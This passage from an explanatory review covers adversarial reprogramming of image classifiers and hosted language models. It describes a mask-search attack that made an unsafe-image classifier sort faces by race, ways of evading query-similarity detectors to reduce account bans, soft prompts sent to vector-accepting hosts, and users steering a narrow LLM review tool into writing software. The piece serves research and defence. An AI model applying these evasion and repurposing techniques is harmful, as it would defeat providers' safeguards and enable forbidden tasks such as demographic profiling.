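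*Everyone's a little bit racist*, from October 2026, returns to changing the input. It uses a genetic algorithm to find a mask that divides the image into rectangles and changes the brightness, colour, compression or shape in each one. The algorithm keeps the best of a set of candidate masks, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats. The best mask then serves as a fixed adversarial program.

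One mask made a digit classifier distinguish handwritten As from Bs with 96.5% accuracy. Other masks made Falconsai's unsafe-image classifier sort faces by demographic group. Accuracy was 73%, 84% and 86% in three runs for telling black faces from white ones, and between 64% and 66% for age (above or below 25) and gender. Guessing would give 50% on each task. Combining three masks by weighted vote raised the best accuracies to 87% for race, 68% for age and 69% for gender.

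In 12 runs on the black and white faces, the search always matched white faces to the "unsafe" output. This suggests that the program exploits an association the classifier already had, which an untrained network could have only by accident.

The paper claims its attack is the first that needs no access to the model's parameters, but Tsai and colleagues demonstrated one in 2020. A full search with its attack, using 32 masks, 800 images and 1,000 generations, takes 25.6 million queries, about a thousand times as many as the Clarifai tests. The search took about five hours on a desktop computer running the target model. At the prices Tsai and colleagues paid, it would cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000.

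The search also concentrates on the regions of the image that matter most to the classifier, which it finds with saliency maps. The standard method computes these maps from the network's gradients, which a customer of a closed service doesn't have. The results show that the masks work, but they are weaker evidence that someone could find the masks through a real company's interface.

### Defences

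The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training data. It gave almost no protection against reprogramming in a 2018 test by Elsayed and colleagues. They reprogrammed an adversarially trained Inception V3 network to classify MNIST digits, and it reached 97.5% accuracy, the same as the ordinary version. They suggest that adversarial training prepares a network only for small changes to familiar images, while an adversarial program can be large and surrounds unfamiliar data. They tested only one adversarially trained network, on one task.

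Looking for strange images is not a reliable defence either, because Elsayed and colleagues found that small or nearly invisible programs still worked, though less accurately.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, instead make the network unpredictable. They divide it into blocks, train several versions of each block, and randomly pick one version of each block for every input. With two blocks and 30 versions of each, there are 900 possible networks, and a program has to work on all of them. The protection reduces accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, from 79.2% to 78.7% on CIFAR-10.

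An attacker could reprogram the unprotected CIFAR-10 network to classify MNIST digits with 90.5% or 95.1% accuracy, depending on the size of the trainable input layer. Random switching lowered this accuracy substantially, and more than the other randomised defences tested. Adding a simple pattern to the input had worked poorly even on the unprotected network, which accepts only small images, so the attacker used the more flexible trainable layer. The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights, and it remains open whether switching also stops an attacker who can only query the network.

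Zheng and colleagues' 2022 defence is for cases where the attacker can only query the model. To find a program, the attacker sends many nearly identical images, each differing from the last only by a small random pattern. Their detector converts every image into 256 numbers, stores them, and compares each new image with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same user. If the average distance is below a threshold, it raises an alarm and the provider can block the account.

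The detector clears its memory after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. The table compares a search that starts from nothing with one that starts from a program the attacker has already optimised on another network.

| Target and task | Starting point | Accuracy | Queries | Alarms | Share of possible alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, skin lesions | none | 79.7% | 51,480 | 980 | 97% |
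| AlexNet, skin lesions | program from ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 4,680 | 78 | 85% |
| ResNet-50, retinopathy | none | 78.2% | 134,400 | 2,237 | 85% |
| ResNet-50, retinopathy | program from AlexNet | 77.6% | 14,400 | 193 | 68% |

If the attacker loses an account with every alarm, the first attack needs about 980 accounts and the second about 78. The defence makes attacks harder, but an attacker with a similar network can avoid more than 90% of the account losses on the skin task. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it, and they assumed the provider can store every query indefinitely.

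False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images uploaded in random order would trigger an alarm. A legitimate customer who uploads 10,000 photographs would cause about ten alarms, so a provider could hardly block an account after one alarm. Customers who upload video frames or many pictures of the same product might cause more.

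Ghorbel and colleagues tried to remove the spare capacity that their attack might exploit. When they cut a ResNet-9 to a tenth of its width, its accuracy at recognising emotions barely changed, from 93.7% to 93.5%, but the attacker's accuracy at identifying people from its scores fell from 23.2% to 14.4%. In a network for detecting pneumonia, the same reduction lowered the attacker's accuracy at telling viral from bacterial infections from 76.4% to 54.1%, close to guessing. But an attacker who could see the internal features still reached 75.6%, and for some other networks the reduction made little difference.

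They also trained networks to do badly on a forbidden task while learning the permitted one. This worked poorly against Ghorbel and colleagues' attack. On one emotion classifier, the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 29% to 33%, while the classifier's own accuracy fell from 94% to 67%. The training did protect against an attacker who trained a separate network for the forbidden task, reducing that network's accuracy from 84% to 12%. It also requires the provider to know the forbidden task in advance.

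Providers can alter images before classifying them, but shifting, blurring, recompressing or brightening the masked images in *Everyone's a little bit racist* reduced accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points. Limiting the number of queries should be much more effective against an attack that needs millions of them. The paper predicts that such limits would raise the attacker's costs but does not test them.

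A provider could also return only the top label. This would remove most of the information Tsai and colleagues' method uses, because it relies on small changes in the scores. Other attacks on classifiers work with labels alone, so this would probably make reprogramming harder without preventing it.

### Hosted language models

Most hosted language models accept only text, so an attacker can use a soft prompt only on a service that accepts vectors.

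*Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (Roopa and Roopa, 2026) tested an arrangement of this type. The user's computer converts the text to vectors, alters them, and sends only the altered vectors to a host that runs the language model Qwen3.8-27B with frozen weights. About 30% of the altered vectors were no longer closest to their original token, but the model still answered 80.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 82.3% normally. The method failed to provide the privacy it was designed for, but the experiment shows that a large model can work with vectors that don't correspond exactly to words.

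An attacker has far more freedom with vectors than with text, even though the model may not be able to use most of the bits in a vector. Each vector in this model has 5,120 entries, which take up 81,920 bits at the model's precision, while a text token is one of 248,320 possibilities, or about 18 bits.

Roopa and Roopa trained the alteration by backpropagating through the model, which they could do because its weights are public. An attacker could train a soft prompt for a public model in the same way, but could also run that model without the host, and so would gain only the use of the host's hardware. The host would find it harder to check for forbidden requests, because it would receive no text.

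Using a chatbot for a task its provider never thought of is different from reprogramming it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) points out that a chatbot's user fully controls what the model receives. Providers sell general chatbots to carry out varied instructions, so a user who asks one to sort surnames by origin is using an ability the provider intended to offer. However, most normal chatbot use would count as reprogramming under Ye and colleagues' broader definition of reprogrammability.

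The distinction is less clear for an application with a narrow purpose, such as summarising customer reviews. *LLM in the Middle* treats such applications separately from chatbots because the application, not the user, queries the model. A user who persuades the review tool to write software takes computing power that the company meant for something else. This resembles the theft that Elsayed and colleagues described, but it exploits the model's training to follow instructions and needs no optimised program.

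Elsayed and colleagues also worried that attackers could turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots. A modern assistant can write spam if someone asks and its safeguards fail, so this threat no longer depends on adversarial reprogramming.

The research describes how attackers could use reprogramming but reports no criminal case. Elsayed and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both give the hypothetical example of solving CAPTCHAs, and the traffic camera in *Everyone's a little bit racist* is also hypothetical. The people who reprogrammed Clarifai's and Microsoft's services were researchers. A real case could easily go unnoticed, though, because the provider would see only valid requests with unusual images.

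### What untrained networks change for an attacker

A classifier that a provider trained only for a harmless task can, in principle, be made to do other tasks, since even an untrained network can be made to classify digits or clothing. Training on a narrow task can make reprogramming harder, as it did for AlexNet trained on Chinese digits, but it gives no general guarantee.

Ghorbel and colleagues similarly argue that the EU's AI Act, which classifies systems by the risk of their intended task, wrongly assumes that a model is unlikely to learn any other task. Their tests on related tasks support their argument, because a model that recognises emotions evidently also learns something about identity. The random-network results matter less for regulation, since a regulator has little reason to worry about a task that the attacker could do just as well without the network.

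For MNIST, classifying digits without the network also takes less computation. A linear classifier needs only 7,840 multiplications per digit and is slightly more accurate than most of Englert and Lazić's random networks. To use one of those networks with the blending method, the attacker has to add the program to the digit at 150,528 pixel values, which alone takes about 19 times as many operations. The attacker would then still have to upload the image.

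The labelled data that an attacker needs to find a program would also be enough to train a small model. *Model Privacy* (2025) cites a 2016 result that 100 queries, costing less than a dollar, could copy a digit classifier. The copy performs the service's original task rather than a new one, but its low cost shows that an attacker gains little by stealing a simple classifier repeatedly.

Trained models are more valuable targets because they can supply knowledge that the attacker's data lacks. For example, Vergara-Browne and colleagues' language model had mathematical ability only after pretraining. A program found from a few hundred examples is unlikely to replace such knowledge. But an attacker who can download a similar trained model can adapt it privately, without paying for queries or risking detection.

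Reprogramming a hosted model therefore makes the most sense when the model is much better than anything the attacker can download, or when using it costs nothing. But an attacker who wants someone else to take the blame might accept a less accurate and more expensive classifier, as long as the forbidden task runs on the provider's computers.
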